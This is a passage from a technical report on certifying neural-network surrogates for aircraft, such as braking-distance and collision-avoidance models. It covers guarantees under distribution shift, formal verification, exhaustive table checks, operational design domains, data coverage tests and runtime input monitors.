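(*K* + 1)(1 − α + *s*), rounded up.

For *s* = 0.142, the margin becomes the 1,885th error. The engineers aim for about 94% on the calibration data to be sure of 80% in service.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on a simulated F-16. The task was to predict, from the first part of a flight, whether the aircraft would stay at or above 60 feet. They created variations of one simulated flight by adding random noise to the height, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for service. A neural network trained on 500 of the calibration flights predicted the last five time steps. Each of 50 repetitions used 2,000 new calibration flights and 100 service flights. When they applied the margin directly to the predicted safety score, only the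 robust version reached the intended 80%. Two other versions, which first bounded the individual predictions, were conservative enough to reach 80% even without an allowance for shift.

In this test, the researchers used *s* = 0.142 for a one-sixth increase in noise. In a second test, a robot arm picked up a box from a random position in a 20-centimetre square, and for deployment they shifted the square one centimetre along both axes. The two distributions of starting positions were then almost 0.1 apart. A distance of 0.01 between calibration landings and real ones would therefore be a very close match.

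The method works only if the distance *s* is smaller than the tolerated rate α. As *s* approaches α, the required number of calibration examples grows without limit, and beyond that point no finite margin is enough. The F-16 example needs at least 17 calibration flights. For a braking surrogate with a tolerated rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴, the method would not work at a distance of 0.01 with any amount of data.

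Engineers also need a value for *s*. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from 800 robot trajectories of each kind. They compared only the errors from these trajectories, since the distributions of errors cannot be further apart than the distributions of trajectories. Before an aircraft enters service, engineers have no real landings to compare, so *s* starts as an assumption that they can check only against later flights. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) applies a similar allowance to a surrogate that predicts a system's motion, by enlarging the set of states that the system might reach.

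### Guarantees over a whole domain

Other methods do not need the input distribution *P*, because they show that the surrogate overestimates at every point in a stated domain. Engineers still have to choose the domain, and the guarantee does not cover landings outside it.

*Overestimation learning with guarantees* builds the property into training. It assumes that the reference model is monotonic, meaning its output never falls when an input rises. The researchers divide the domain into boxes and require the network's output at each box's lowest corner to be at least the reference model's output at that box's highest corner. They call these requirements majoring points.

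Suppose speed is the only input, one box runs from 130 to 135 knots, and the reference model gives 1,300 metres at 135 knots. The network must then give at least 1,300 metres at 130 knots. If its output never falls as speed rises, it also gives at least 1,300 metres at 132 knots, where the reference model gives at most 1,300. The network is monotonic because it uses only non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease.

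The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. With six inputs, dividing each range into 10 parts gives a million boxes, and dividing it into 20 gives 64 million. An adaptive version splits a box only while the reference model varies noticeably within it. On a test function with two inputs, it needed between 3,315 and 14,898 points, depending on the smallest box size, compared with 22,500 for a uniform grid.

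The larger drawback was lower accuracy. On the six-input aircraft simulation, an ordinary network had a root-mean-square error of 3.3 but overestimated on only 65% of test inputs. When the researchers added 300 to every training output, the network overestimated on all 75,000 test inputs with an error of 302.6, but there was no proof that it would always overestimate. Majoring points provided that proof with an error of 309.3, more than 90 times that of the ordinary network. Much of this error came from the size of the boxes, since the required outputs were on average 263 above the reference model's output at the same corner. On a different dataset, the probabilistic correction raised the root-mean-square error about fourfold. The researchers nevertheless considered the majoring-point results acceptable for their application.

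Formal verification instead checks a network after training. For a box of inputs, software encloses the network's output between two linear functions and calculates the lowest output those functions allow. If this value is at least the reference model's highest value in the box, the surrogate is proven to overestimate throughout the box. Because the reference model is monotonic, its highest value is again at the box's worst corner. If the bounds are too loose, the software splits the box and tries again. According to Ducoffe, the splitting requires no new runs of the reference model.

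Incomplete verification methods are fast and work with smooth activation functions such as softsign, but they leave some input boxes undecided. Complete methods eventually decide every box, but they are slower, and most can handle only piecewise-linear networks. Ducoffe compared one of each on three collision-avoidance networks, each with 304,000 input boxes. The incomplete method proved between 70% and 84% of the boxes safe in 7 to 15 minutes. The complete method took between 4 hours 20 minutes and 198 hours. The monotonicity check on the braking-distance network took less than 10 hours on a laptop.

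Airbus researchers have extended this work to other properties. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) describes local stability, which requires the output to stay within set limits when the inputs change slightly, for example by 5%. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) studies this property in networks that replace demanding engineering simulations. A 2025 tutorial at Airbus, *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, covered "hypersafety" properties, which compare two or more runs of a network. One example is monotonicity, which compares a faster landing with a slower one.

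Recent work addresses two weaknesses of these proofs. First, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold on an aircraft computer, which rounds every result. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) studies how to keep safety guarantees for neural network controllers under finite precision. Second, a failed proof often gives little information about which inputs are dangerous. *BernBRS* (2026) works backwards from an outcome. For a simulated controller, it identified states that certainly lead to a fall and states that certainly do not, leaving an undecided region between them. On a braking surrogate, such a method could map where underestimates occur, but it applies only to networks built from Bernstein polynomials. For an existing language model, the researchers had to train a Bernstein copy of part of the network. The copy gave the same prediction as the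 original on 99.2% of the development sentences, but the certificates cover only the copy.

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* bounds the difference between a network and the dynamical system it imitates. Engineers can then treat the network's error as a disturbance of known maximum size. This is useful when equations that software can analyse define the correct output, but the Airbus reference model is a black box that engineers can only run.

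### Checking every entry in a table

If the reference is a finite table, engineers can check every entry. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, August 2026) does this for two open-source collision-avoidance systems: HCAS, which advises pilots to turn, and VCAS, which advises them to climb or descend. Both are simplified versions of ACAS X, the planned successor to the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry now. The original tables need at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte.

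The researchers trained small networks to reproduce the tables, then ran them on every entry and stored the right answer wherever a network was wrong. In flight, the software checks these stored answers first and uses the network only if it finds none. The combined system therefore matches the original tables at every entry. Because the data covers every entry, the researchers used it for both training and testing and encouraged the networks to memorise it.

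| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks got right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Total training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Time per answer on a workstation processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Stored corrections take up over 99% of the VCAS total, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce it to about 20 MiB. A full-scale system would be much larger. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas the real standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. The researchers estimate that each part of the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion entries.

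The guarantee applies only at the table entries. A real encounter almost always falls between entries, and the software rounds it to the nearest one. If the 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding may change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. An earlier version of Safety Nets proved agreement across continuous boxes of inputs, but only for one value of the time to closest approach and one pair of speeds.

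In its Concept Paper, EASA asks applicants for measurable limits on how much worse a model performs on new inputs, and acknowledges that statistical limits are typically too loose for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that an exhaustive check satisfies this objective with a limit of zero. Proposed Issue 03 splits the objective into a theoretical limit and a check of the finished model, and Christensen and colleagues expect Safety Nets to satisfy the second part. Their argument depends on EASA accepting the set of table entries as the domain.

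A similar check would be slow for a braking surrogate. With 50 values for each of six inputs, the reference model would have to run 15.6 billion times, which takes about six months at a millisecond per run. Engineers would also have to round inputs to the grid carefully. If the reference model is monotonic, they could round each input towards the value that gives a longer stopping distance, such as a higher speed or greater mass, so that an overestimate at the grid point also covers the actual landing.

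### From an aircraft safety target to a model requirement

None of these methods determines how small ε needs to be. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a requirement of this kind from the aircraft's safety assessment. Its example is a camera system that detects No Entry signs during taxiing and warns the crew if the aircraft approaches one.

The assessment classifies a missing warning as minor, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. It allows missed signs to account for 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight encounters two signs, so the probability of missing a given sign must be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴.

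The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the software confirms the sign if at least six of them contain a detection. It therefore misses the sign when seven or more images fail. If each image fails independently with probability *q*, the probability of missing the sign is

Σ C(12, *i*) *q*ⁱ (1 − *q*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. This equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *q* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which would give a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The network can thus miss one image in 10 while the system misses only one sign in 20,000.

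To determine how much data would support this requirement, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2*h*²),

where *h* is the tolerated difference between the measured and true error rates. Setting *h* to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 10⁻³ gives 26,393 independent images from a representative distribution.

Pai acknowledges that successive video images are not independent. Glare that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, all 12 images succeed or fail together, and a network that misses 10% of images also misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the target. Pai responds that the calculation only sets requirements, which engineers must verify with realistic, correlated images. Meeting the image requirement therefore does not by itself show that the system meets the sign requirement. Showing that directly, with 95% confidence,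 would take about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign with no misses.

Pai also warns that *q* stays constant only while the input distribution is stable. Half of the gap between 0.1 and 0.124 covers sampling error. The other half would cover a total variation distance of 0.012, or about a 10% increase in how often the most difficult images occur.

The same reasoning shows how much distribution shift the braking surrogate can tolerate. Suppose the assessment classes a dangerous underestimate as major, with a target of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and an average flight lasts two hours. If one underestimate in 100 is large enough to be dangerous, the surrogate may underestimate on up to 2 × 10⁻³ of landings. This is five times the guaranteed 4 × 10⁻⁴, so the guarantee is sufficient as long as no kind of landing becomes more than five times as common as in the calibration data. If an airline went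 from 5% to 40% wet landings, they would be eight times as common, and its engineers would need a new calibration set with more wet runways.

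## Defining the operating conditions and checking that the data cover them

A new calibration set with more wet runways helps only if someone has stated how often the airline will land on them. The other guarantees for the braking-distance surrogate also depend on a domain or a distribution that engineers choose. Reviewers can check these choices against the data only if the engineers write them down.

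### From the aircraft's domain to the network's

Aircraft designers already specify an operational domain, the conditions in which an aircraft must work. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines it as all the foreseeable operating conditions in which the product has to fulfil its missions. Designers allocate parts of this domain to each system and component, as they do with requirements. The part allocated to a learned component is refined to suit it and becomes that component's operational design domain (ODD).

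Their example starts with a flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound). A learned component handles only takeoff, so its operational design domain (ODD) runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers have too few takeoff records from below sea level to train a network there, so they restrict the network itself to altitudes of zero and above. The surrounding software must then prevent inputs from lower altitudes from reaching the network. In service, heavy cargo aircraft may exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. Either the component was never intended for cargo aircraft, or the requirements omitted a condition and the limit should have been Mach 0.5.

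Kaakai and colleagues sort ODD parameters into environmental ones such as wind, operational ones such as speed, and system health. The jammed-flap landing shows why the ODD should include system health. Unless the ODD states whether the flaps work, nobody can tell whether a landing at 140 knots in a 45-tonne aircraft is a valid input.

EASA turns this refinement into objectives in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper. The applicant, the company seeking approval, defines the operational domain (objective CO-04), then defines the ODD's parameters and traces them to the operational domain where possible (DA-03). Some parameters, such as the blur in a camera image, have no counterpart at aircraft level. A parameter's range in the ODD can be narrower than its range at aircraft level if the network performs poorly near the limits, or occasionally wider if extra data improve the network. The range of one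 parameter may also depend on the value of another.

Further objectives connect the ODD to the data. The applicant sets requirements for the data's origin, accuracy, completeness and representativeness (DA-04), and experts review the ODD's parameters, ranges and dependencies (DA-07). The applicant then collects data to match the ODD (DM-01) and verifies that the data meet those requirements (DM-07). EASA leaves the choice of methods largely open.

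In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, propose a procedure that begins with a plain description of who will use the system and how, including situations beyond its limits. From this they derive the operational domain, divide the system into functions, define an operational design domain (ODD) for each learned component and choose the network's inputs.

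The procedure was applied to PYCASX, which combines the collision-avoidance systems HCAS and VCAS. Its operational domain covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and airspeeds up to 600 knots, and excludes adverse weather. VCAS advises pilots only to climb or descend, so its operational design domain (ODD) omits latitude and longitude and replaces absolute altitude with the altitude difference between the two aircraft. Engineers calculate the largest relevant difference from the maximum vertical rate and the longest warning time. For example, two aircraft each moving vertically toward the other at 5,000 feet per minute can close a 10,000-foot gap in one minute. Flight rules and route type stay in the ODD because they affect how aircraft behave and therefore how often each kind of encounter occurs.

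Werner and colleagues write the operational domain as a table, in a format adapted from a standard for self-driving cars. Each row includes or excludes a condition. For the ODD they add two columns, one for the assumed distribution of each parameter and one for the sensor that supplies it. A table for the braking-distance surrogate might look like this, with illustrative values:

| Group | Parameter | Include or exclude | Values | Basis for the assumed distribution | Source in flight |
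|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Runway slope | Include | −2% to 2% | Landings per runway | Airport database |
| Scenery | Airport altitude | Include | −1,000 to 8,000 feet | Landings per airport | Airport database |
| Environment | Surface state | Include | Six listed states | Runway reports by month | Crew entry |
| Environment | Air temperature | Include | −20 to 40 °C | Weather records | Temperature sensor |
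| Environment | Wind along the runway | Include | 10-knot tailwind to 30-knot headwind | Weather records and landing directions | Crew entry |
| Aircraft | Mass | Include | 45 to 65 tonnes | Recorded landings | Flight management computer |
| Aircraft | Approach speed | Include | Within 5 knots of the speed required for the mass | Recorded landings | Air data sensors |
| Aircraft | Braking setting | Include | Low, medium, high | Airline procedures | Selector switch |
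| Aircraft | Jammed flaps | Exclude | Any | None | Flap position sensors |

In this format, leaving out a condition means assuming that it has no effect, and the engineers have to confirm that assumption. The table above omits tyre wear and rubber deposits on the runway, both of which affect stopping distance. It also gives each parameter its own distribution, so it cannot show that storms often bring wet runways and strong winds together.

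### Extreme, invalid and rare inputs

Kaakai and colleagues classify inputs by where they lie relative to the ODD and whether they belong there. The braking examples below apply their categories to the surrogate.

| Category | Meaning | Takeoff example | Braking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct and well inside the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet | 55 tonnes, wet runway, 3-knot tailwind |
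| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level | 10-knot tailwind |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination the component must handle | Mach 0.4 at sea level | Heaviest aircraft with a 10-knot tailwind |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that should not occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways | Snow-covered runway at 40 °C |
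| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.45 | 15-knot tailwind |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of a data error | 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 | Tailwind recorded as a headwind |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD on every listed parameter, but invalid because of an unlisted one | Unusually warm air | Badly worn tyres |

An input's category depends on which ODD it is compared with. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the takeoff network but a nominal input for the component that contains it, because that component's ODD extends below sea level. The categories don't describe how often an input occurs, so a landing with a 9-knot tailwind is nominal even if it is rare.

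Engineers can test edge and corner cases by generating inputs at the limits. Inliers and novelties are harder to deal with because they look like nominal inputs. Kaakai and colleagues suggest checking inputs against independent sources to find inliers. For example, software could compare the wind the crew enter with the wind the aircraft's sensors measure.

They consider novelties potentially undetectable in service, because engineers would already have made an ODD parameter of any feature that revealed them. That is true only of features the engineers thought of and could practically measure. Maintenance staff can measure tyre wear, for instance, even if the network has no input for it. Sometimes a novelty also produces an output outside the plausible range, which software can catch. Otherwise, the main protection is a careful search for relevant parameters during development. Outliers in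 service can also show that the ODD is too narrow, as the cargo takeoffs do, and engineers then have to decide whether to extend it.

### Boxes, convex hulls and regions learned from data

The simplest ODD is a box containing every input whose parameters are all within their ranges. A convex hull fits the data more tightly. With two parameters, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the data points. A region learned from data can also have dents, holes and separate parts.

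Suppose a version of the braking network takes air temperature and the depth of water or snow on the runway as inputs. The airline has records of landings in snow between −15 and −5 °C and in rain between 5 and 25 °C, with depths of 2 to 6 millimetres in both cases. An aircraft lands at 0 °C with 4 millimetres on the runway. This landing is inside both the box and the convex hull, because it lies halfway between a snow landing at −5 °C and a rain landing at 5 °C, both with a depth of 4 millimetres. A region that follows the records closely would exclude it, since the nearest recorded landings are 5 degrees away.

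The exclusion is useful because ice near its melting point can be covered by a film of water that leaves tyres with almost no grip, and the network would not learn this from either the cold snow landings or the rain landings. The hull still improves on the box in other cases. For example, a hull around recorded masses and speeds would exclude the jammed-flap landing, which a box would accept.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build a learned region automatically. They merge records that are closer together than the sensors can distinguish, then use each remaining record as an anchor. For an input *x*, anchor *i* contributes a score of

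αᵢ(*x*) = exp( −½ Σₖ (*x*ₖ − *x*ᵢₖ)² / σᵢₖ² ),

where *k* runs over the parameters and σᵢₖ is the anchor's width along parameter *k*. The score is 1 at the anchor, 0.14 at a distance of two widths and 0.0003 at four. The scores combine as

α(*x*) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(*x*)),

so two anchors that contribute 0.5 and 0.4 give a total of 0.7. The input is inside the ODD if the total reaches a threshold.

The widths depend on how closely the anchors are spaced. The largest width is the median distance between nearest neighbours multiplied by √(ln *N*), where *N* is the number of anchors. For 622,110 anchors, this is about 3.7 times the median distance. Isolated anchors get much smaller widths, so one odd record cannot bring a large area into the ODD. If engineers have examples of conditions to exclude, the software reduces the widths of the most influential anchors until the score at every example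 is below a set limit. To choose the threshold, the researchers hold back some valid records and use conformal prediction to limit the share of similar records that the ODD will wrongly exclude.

The method was tested on VCAS and HCAS, whose permitted ranges are known, using 622,110 anchors for VCAS and 385,925 for HCAS. Half of the million test inputs for each system were spread evenly over slightly more than the permitted ranges, and the other half lay near anchors. More than 99% of the inputs the method accepted were within the known ODD. But with a threshold set to exclude 10% of valid records, it accepted only 59% of the valid VCAS inputs and 46% of the valid HCAS inputs. The 10% figure applies to inputs that resemble the records, and many test inputs came from parts of the ODD that the records did not cover.

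In another test, the researchers removed one region from the VCAS data. A convex hull around the remaining data accepted 55% of test points from the removed region, while the learned region accepted 4.2%. When the researchers supplied points from the removed region as examples to exclude, the learned region accepted only 0.55%.

The method is less reliable when data are sparse and there are many parameters. In an artificial example with five parameters and a fixed threshold, the volume shared by the learned and true regions was at most 3% of the volume of their union with the default widths, and up to 59% with smaller widths. Calibrating the threshold controls how many valid inputs the region excludes, but not how many invalid ones it admits. These limitations matter for a braking surrogate with six or eight inputs.

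Christensen and colleagues also caution that the region shows only where data exist, so it would include unsafe conditions if crews regularly landed in them. They therefore intend the method to support expert definitions of an ODD rather than replace them. For the landing at 0 °C, engineers could run the reference model in those conditions and add the results to the training data, provided the model is accurate there.

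### Completeness

Merging repeated records makes the learned region reflect which conditions occurred but not how often. Completeness and representativeness, two properties of a dataset that people often confuse, differ in the same way. A dataset is complete if it contains examples from every part of the ODD, at a chosen level of detail. It is representative if conditions occur in it about as often as they will in service. An airline's last 100,000 landings may be representative of its operations even if none were on slush. A dataset with equal numbers of dry, wet and slush landings covers all three surfaces, but almost no airline lands on them in those proportions.

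EASA's anticipated way of meeting a further objective, DM-08, calls for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", with enough completeness and representativeness. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the literature still lacks a comprehensive process that satisfies both requirements.

To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing each parameter's range into bins and counting the examples in each cell, meaning each combination of bins. The number of cells grows very quickly as parameters are added. Eight parameters with ten bins each make 100 million cells, and the 544,000 training examples for the braking surrogate could fill at most about 0.5% of them.

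When a reference model generates the data, computing time is the main limit on filling the cells. At a millisecond per run, 100 million runs take 28 hours, but at a second per run they take more than three years. An airline with 1,000 landings a day would need 274 years to record 100 million landings, and most would fall in cells that already had examples.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, reduce the number of cells before counting them. Engineers merge related parameters, work out how the rest depend on each other, and remove combinations that are impossible or harmless. They then divide what remains into cells and calculate

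coverage = cells with at least one example / all remaining cells.

The method requires a coverage of 1. Software lists the empty cells, and engineers create new scenarios for them until none are left.

The researchers tried this on VCAS. They divided the altitude difference into 100 bins, each aircraft's vertical rate into 32 bins, and the time to closest approach into 60 bins. With nine possible values for the previous advisory, this gives 55.3 million cells. They then kept the other aircraft in level flight and ignored the previous advisory, which left 192,000 cells.

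Two rules about the aircraft's motion reduced this further. The aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, and the researchers count a vertical separation of 100 feet or less as a near-collision. With τ seconds left, an encounter can therefore become a near-collision only if the difference in altitude is at most

100 + (3,200 / 60) × τ feet.

With six seconds left, the limit is 420 feet. With about 26 seconds or more left, it covers the whole 1,500-foot ODD range. Another rule removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. Together, the rules left 76,416 cells.

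Their existing simulations had produced 1.97 million records, but these filled only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.4%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 left after the rules were applied (2.6%). Each filled cell held about 300 records on average, and the rules had removed more than two-thirds of the filled cells. The researchers had not designed the simulations for coverage, so low figures were to be expected, but no one could have inferred them from the number of records alone.

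Stefani and colleagues describe their reduction as conservative, but parts of it are open to question. The altitude rule allows for a pilot who suddenly climbs or descends at the maximum rate. But the rule about aircraft moving apart assumes that they will continue to do so, although a wrong advisory could send one back towards the other. If engineers do not test those cells, they may never discover such an advisory. Ignoring the previous advisory is also risky, because the version of VCAS in the Safety Nets study has a separate network for each of the nine previous advisories. A cell can count as covered even if eight of those networks have never processed an input from it.

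Similar steps can shrink the braking-distance problem. The table below starts with the eight included parameters of the illustrative ODD.

| Step | Cells left | Most that 544,000 examples can fill | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bins for each parameter | 100 million | 0.5% | Surrogate errors vary little within a bin |
| Six surface states and three braking settings, instead of ten bins each | 18 million | 3% | The two lists are complete |
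| At most five speed bins for each mass | 9 million | 6% | The flaps work and crews fly the required speed |
| Temperature and airport altitude merged into air density | 900,000 | 60% | Temperature matters only through air density |
| Three slope bins instead of ten | 270,000 | 100% | Experts are right that the effect of slope is small and smooth |

Merging temperature and altitude removes 90% of the remaining cells, but the assumption behind the merge is wrong near freezing, where temperature also determines whether a wet runway is icy. Stefani and colleagues recommend checking merged parameters by temporarily using finer ranges and looking for new safety-critical behaviour. Engineers can also discard combinations that past data suggest are very unlikely, but only if the authority accepts that those cells will remain empty.

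If the 544,000 examples fell at random across the final 270,000 cells, about 13% of the cells, or 36,000, would be empty. The engineers could fill them by running the reference model 36,000 more times.

However, Stefani and colleagues count a cell as covered after one example, which they acknowledge does not show that the network behaves correctly there. To show with 95% confidence that a surrogate underestimates on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs in a cell, engineers need about 3,000 random examples from that cell with no underestimates. Testing 270,000 cells this way would take about 810 million examples. Formal proofs over whole boxes of inputs avoid this sampling problem where they are feasible.

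The choice of bins also matters. An aircraft's kinetic energy is 8.5% higher at 125 knots than at 120, so an example at 120 knots may be little evidence about a landing at 125. Stefani and colleagues recommend finer bins where a parameter has more influence on safety, but in their case study they relied on expert judgement and used equal bins throughout each range.

### Representativeness

For EASA, a dataset is representative if its examples are independent and follow the right distribution. Engineers can test single parameters with standard statistics. Suppose 5% of the test data are wet landings, but an airline's records show 70 wet landings in 1,000, where 50 would match the test data. The chi-square test adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected number:

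(70 − 50)² / 50 + (930 − 950)² / 950 ≈ 8.4.

If the airline's true share of wet landings were 5%, a result this large would occur only about 0.4% of the time, so the engineers should conclude that the test data contain too few of them.

For a continuous parameter such as mass, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which give the share of landings below each mass. If the engineers know the distribution in the test data exactly and compare it with *n* recorded landings, the test at the usual 5% level rejects a match when the gap exceeds about 1.36/√*n*. This threshold is about 0.14 for 100 landings and 0.014 for 10,000. Passing the test does not show that the distributions are close enough for the Airbus guarantee, which is greatly weakened by a total variation distance of just 0.01. The total variation distance is never smaller than the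 gap between the cumulative distributions and can be much larger.

Tests on single parameters also miss changes in how parameters combine. Suppose 10% of landings are on a wet runway and 10% have a strong tailwind, both in the test data and in service. If engineers generated the two conditions independently, 1% of the test landings have both. If storms bring both to the same airports, the share in service could be as high as 10%. Every single-parameter test would pass, even though the hazardous combination could be up to ten times as common in service as in the test data.

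According to EASA, such tests may be too shallow for images because nobody can list every possible background. One alternative it describes comes from its work with Daedalean, a Swiss developer of camera-based landing systems. Engineers build a function that estimates the probability that a dataset comes from the intended distribution. They then verify that it gives high values for suitable datasets and low values for unsuitable ones, though this verification depends on which unsuitable datasets they try.

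Improving completeness can make a dataset less representative, because engineers add examples of rare conditions until they are no longer rare in the data. Engineers can keep separate test sets for completeness and representativeness, or they can measure the underestimate rate for each group of conditions and weight each rate by that group's expected share of landings. The second method lets them sample slush landings heavily without exaggerating how often those landings occur, but they still need an estimate of each group's share.

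### How well the available tests work

EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), to find out which of the proposed methods work in practice. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. The *MLEAP Final Report* (2024) identifies more than 15 factors that influence data completeness and representativeness, and draws on more than 80 references.

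The consortium tested the most promising methods first on small datasets, then on larger ones that its researchers knew well, and finally on aviation data. The aviation tasks were transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones. The methods gave useful information about tables of numbers and images. For speech, the researchers analysed numerical representations of the recordings but got no useful results.

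The consortium rejected few methods but found none sufficient by itself. Most were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness directly, and none could isolate the influence of individual factors. The consortium describes the information from all the methods as fuzzy and in need of rigorous expert analysis. If a test shows an unusual cluster, for example, an expert has to work out whether it reflects a gap in the data, a sensor problem or a real feature of flights.

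Principal component analysis, one of the methods EASA lists, can hide gaps in the data. It projects data with many parameters onto the two or three directions in which they vary most, so that engineers can look for clusters and empty areas on a plot. A gap can disappear in the projection if other points lie in front of it or behind it. For example, mass and speed might dominate a plot of landings, which could then look evenly filled even if the data included no landings on slush.

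The consortium recommends using both the ODD and the trained model to assess data. Engineers use the ODD to decide what to collect before training begins. They then use the model's errors to find where the data need improvement, as with turboprops in the fuel-flow study. They can measure these errors only where they have test examples, so they still need to search for empty cells.

### What engineers can know before service begins

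EASA identifies obtaining reliable information about distributions as one of the main difficulties in assessing completeness. How much engineers can know about a distribution depends on the parameter and the aircraft. For a braking surrogate on an airliner already in service, flight recorders can provide the masses, speeds and braking settings of past landings. Schedules show which runways the airline uses, and weather archives show how often those runways are wet. For a new aircraft type, engineers have to estimate masses and speeds from similar aircraft and planned routes.

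Weather changes gradually enough for past records to be a useful guide, but an airline can change its routes or braking procedures within weeks. The new system may also change how crews fly. If it shows plenty of spare runway, crews may choose the low braking setting more often, and recordings made before its introduction would not show this.

Records also provide little information about rare combinations of conditions. If 100,000 independent landings include none on slush with a tailwind, the true frequency could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. Landings during the same storm are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

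Engineers can allow for this by stating a range for each frequency instead of a single value. If an airline expects between 5% and 40% of its landings to be wet, and the surrogate underestimates more often on wet runways, the safety assessment should use the underestimation rate calculated with 40% wet landings. Werner and colleagues include assumed distributions in the ODD partly so that engineers can use them for monitoring later. Here, the ODD would give the range and the weather records behind it, and the airline could compare both with its landings from the first months of service.

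## Checking each input during flight

A comparison over the first months of service can reveal that an airline's mix of landings has changed, but it does not protect a crew whose current landing is unlike anything in the data. The aircraft therefore also needs a monitor, a separate function that checks the braking surrogate's inputs before the crew rely on its output. Under objective EXP-05 of EASA's Concept Paper, the system must be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the specified ranges and distribution.

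A check on a single input can meet only part of that objective. It can detect an input that breaks a limit, combines values in an unfamiliar way or produces unusual behaviour in the network, but it cannot detect a change in the mix of landings. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors along these lines. ODD monitors compare operating conditions with written limits, out-of-distribution monitors compare the input with the training data, and out-of-model-scope monitors examine the network's internal values or its answer for signs of an error.

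### Range and consistency rules

The simplest monitor compares each input with its limits. Under the illustrative ODD for the braking surrogate, it would reject a 15-knot tailwind or a mass of 70 tonnes. A monitor can also check two inputs against each other. The ODD requires an approach speed within 5 knots of the speed required for the aircraft's mass, so this check would reject the jammed-flap landing, even though its speed and mass are each within limits. Other checks compare independent sources, such as entered and measured wind, or successive values of the same input. An aircraft cannot gain five tonnes during an approach, so a jump of that size means some input is wrong.

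The thresholds come from the ODD, so a reviewer can trace each one to a written limit. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify rule-based monitors, which is much harder for the monitors described later. But rules cover only conditions that engineers listed and the aircraft can measure. They would accept a landing with badly worn tyres, as well as the landing at 0 °C that lay between the snow and rain records.

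DLR tested such rules in flight in October 2022. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025), a drone stands in for an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing pad. A neural network on board searches the images from a downward-facing camera for people. The drone's operational domain allows heights up to 100 metres and speeds up to 15 metres per second, but the network's ODD is narrower:

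| Parameter | ODD limit | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 20 to 50 metres | People cover fewer pixels from higher up |
| Speed | Up to 10 metres per second | Faster flight can blur the image |
| Camera angle | Within 10 degrees of vertical | Tilt changes how people look |
| Position | Inside four marked areas of the airfield | The background stays uniform |

The researchers made twelve flights, all but the first over mannequins. They planned six of the twelve to fall outside these limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They labelled 587 of the 6,993 recorded images by hand. Across all 587, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. For those inside the ODD, the figures were 87% and 96%.

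Six of the twelve flights contained violations. Violations would be much rarer in normal operations, so the rules would improve the average much less in service. The network also missed 13% of the mannequins inside its ODD, and no range rule would have flagged those images. The researchers calculated the improvement by sorting images after the flights, and had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot.

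### Translating a written ODD into a monitor

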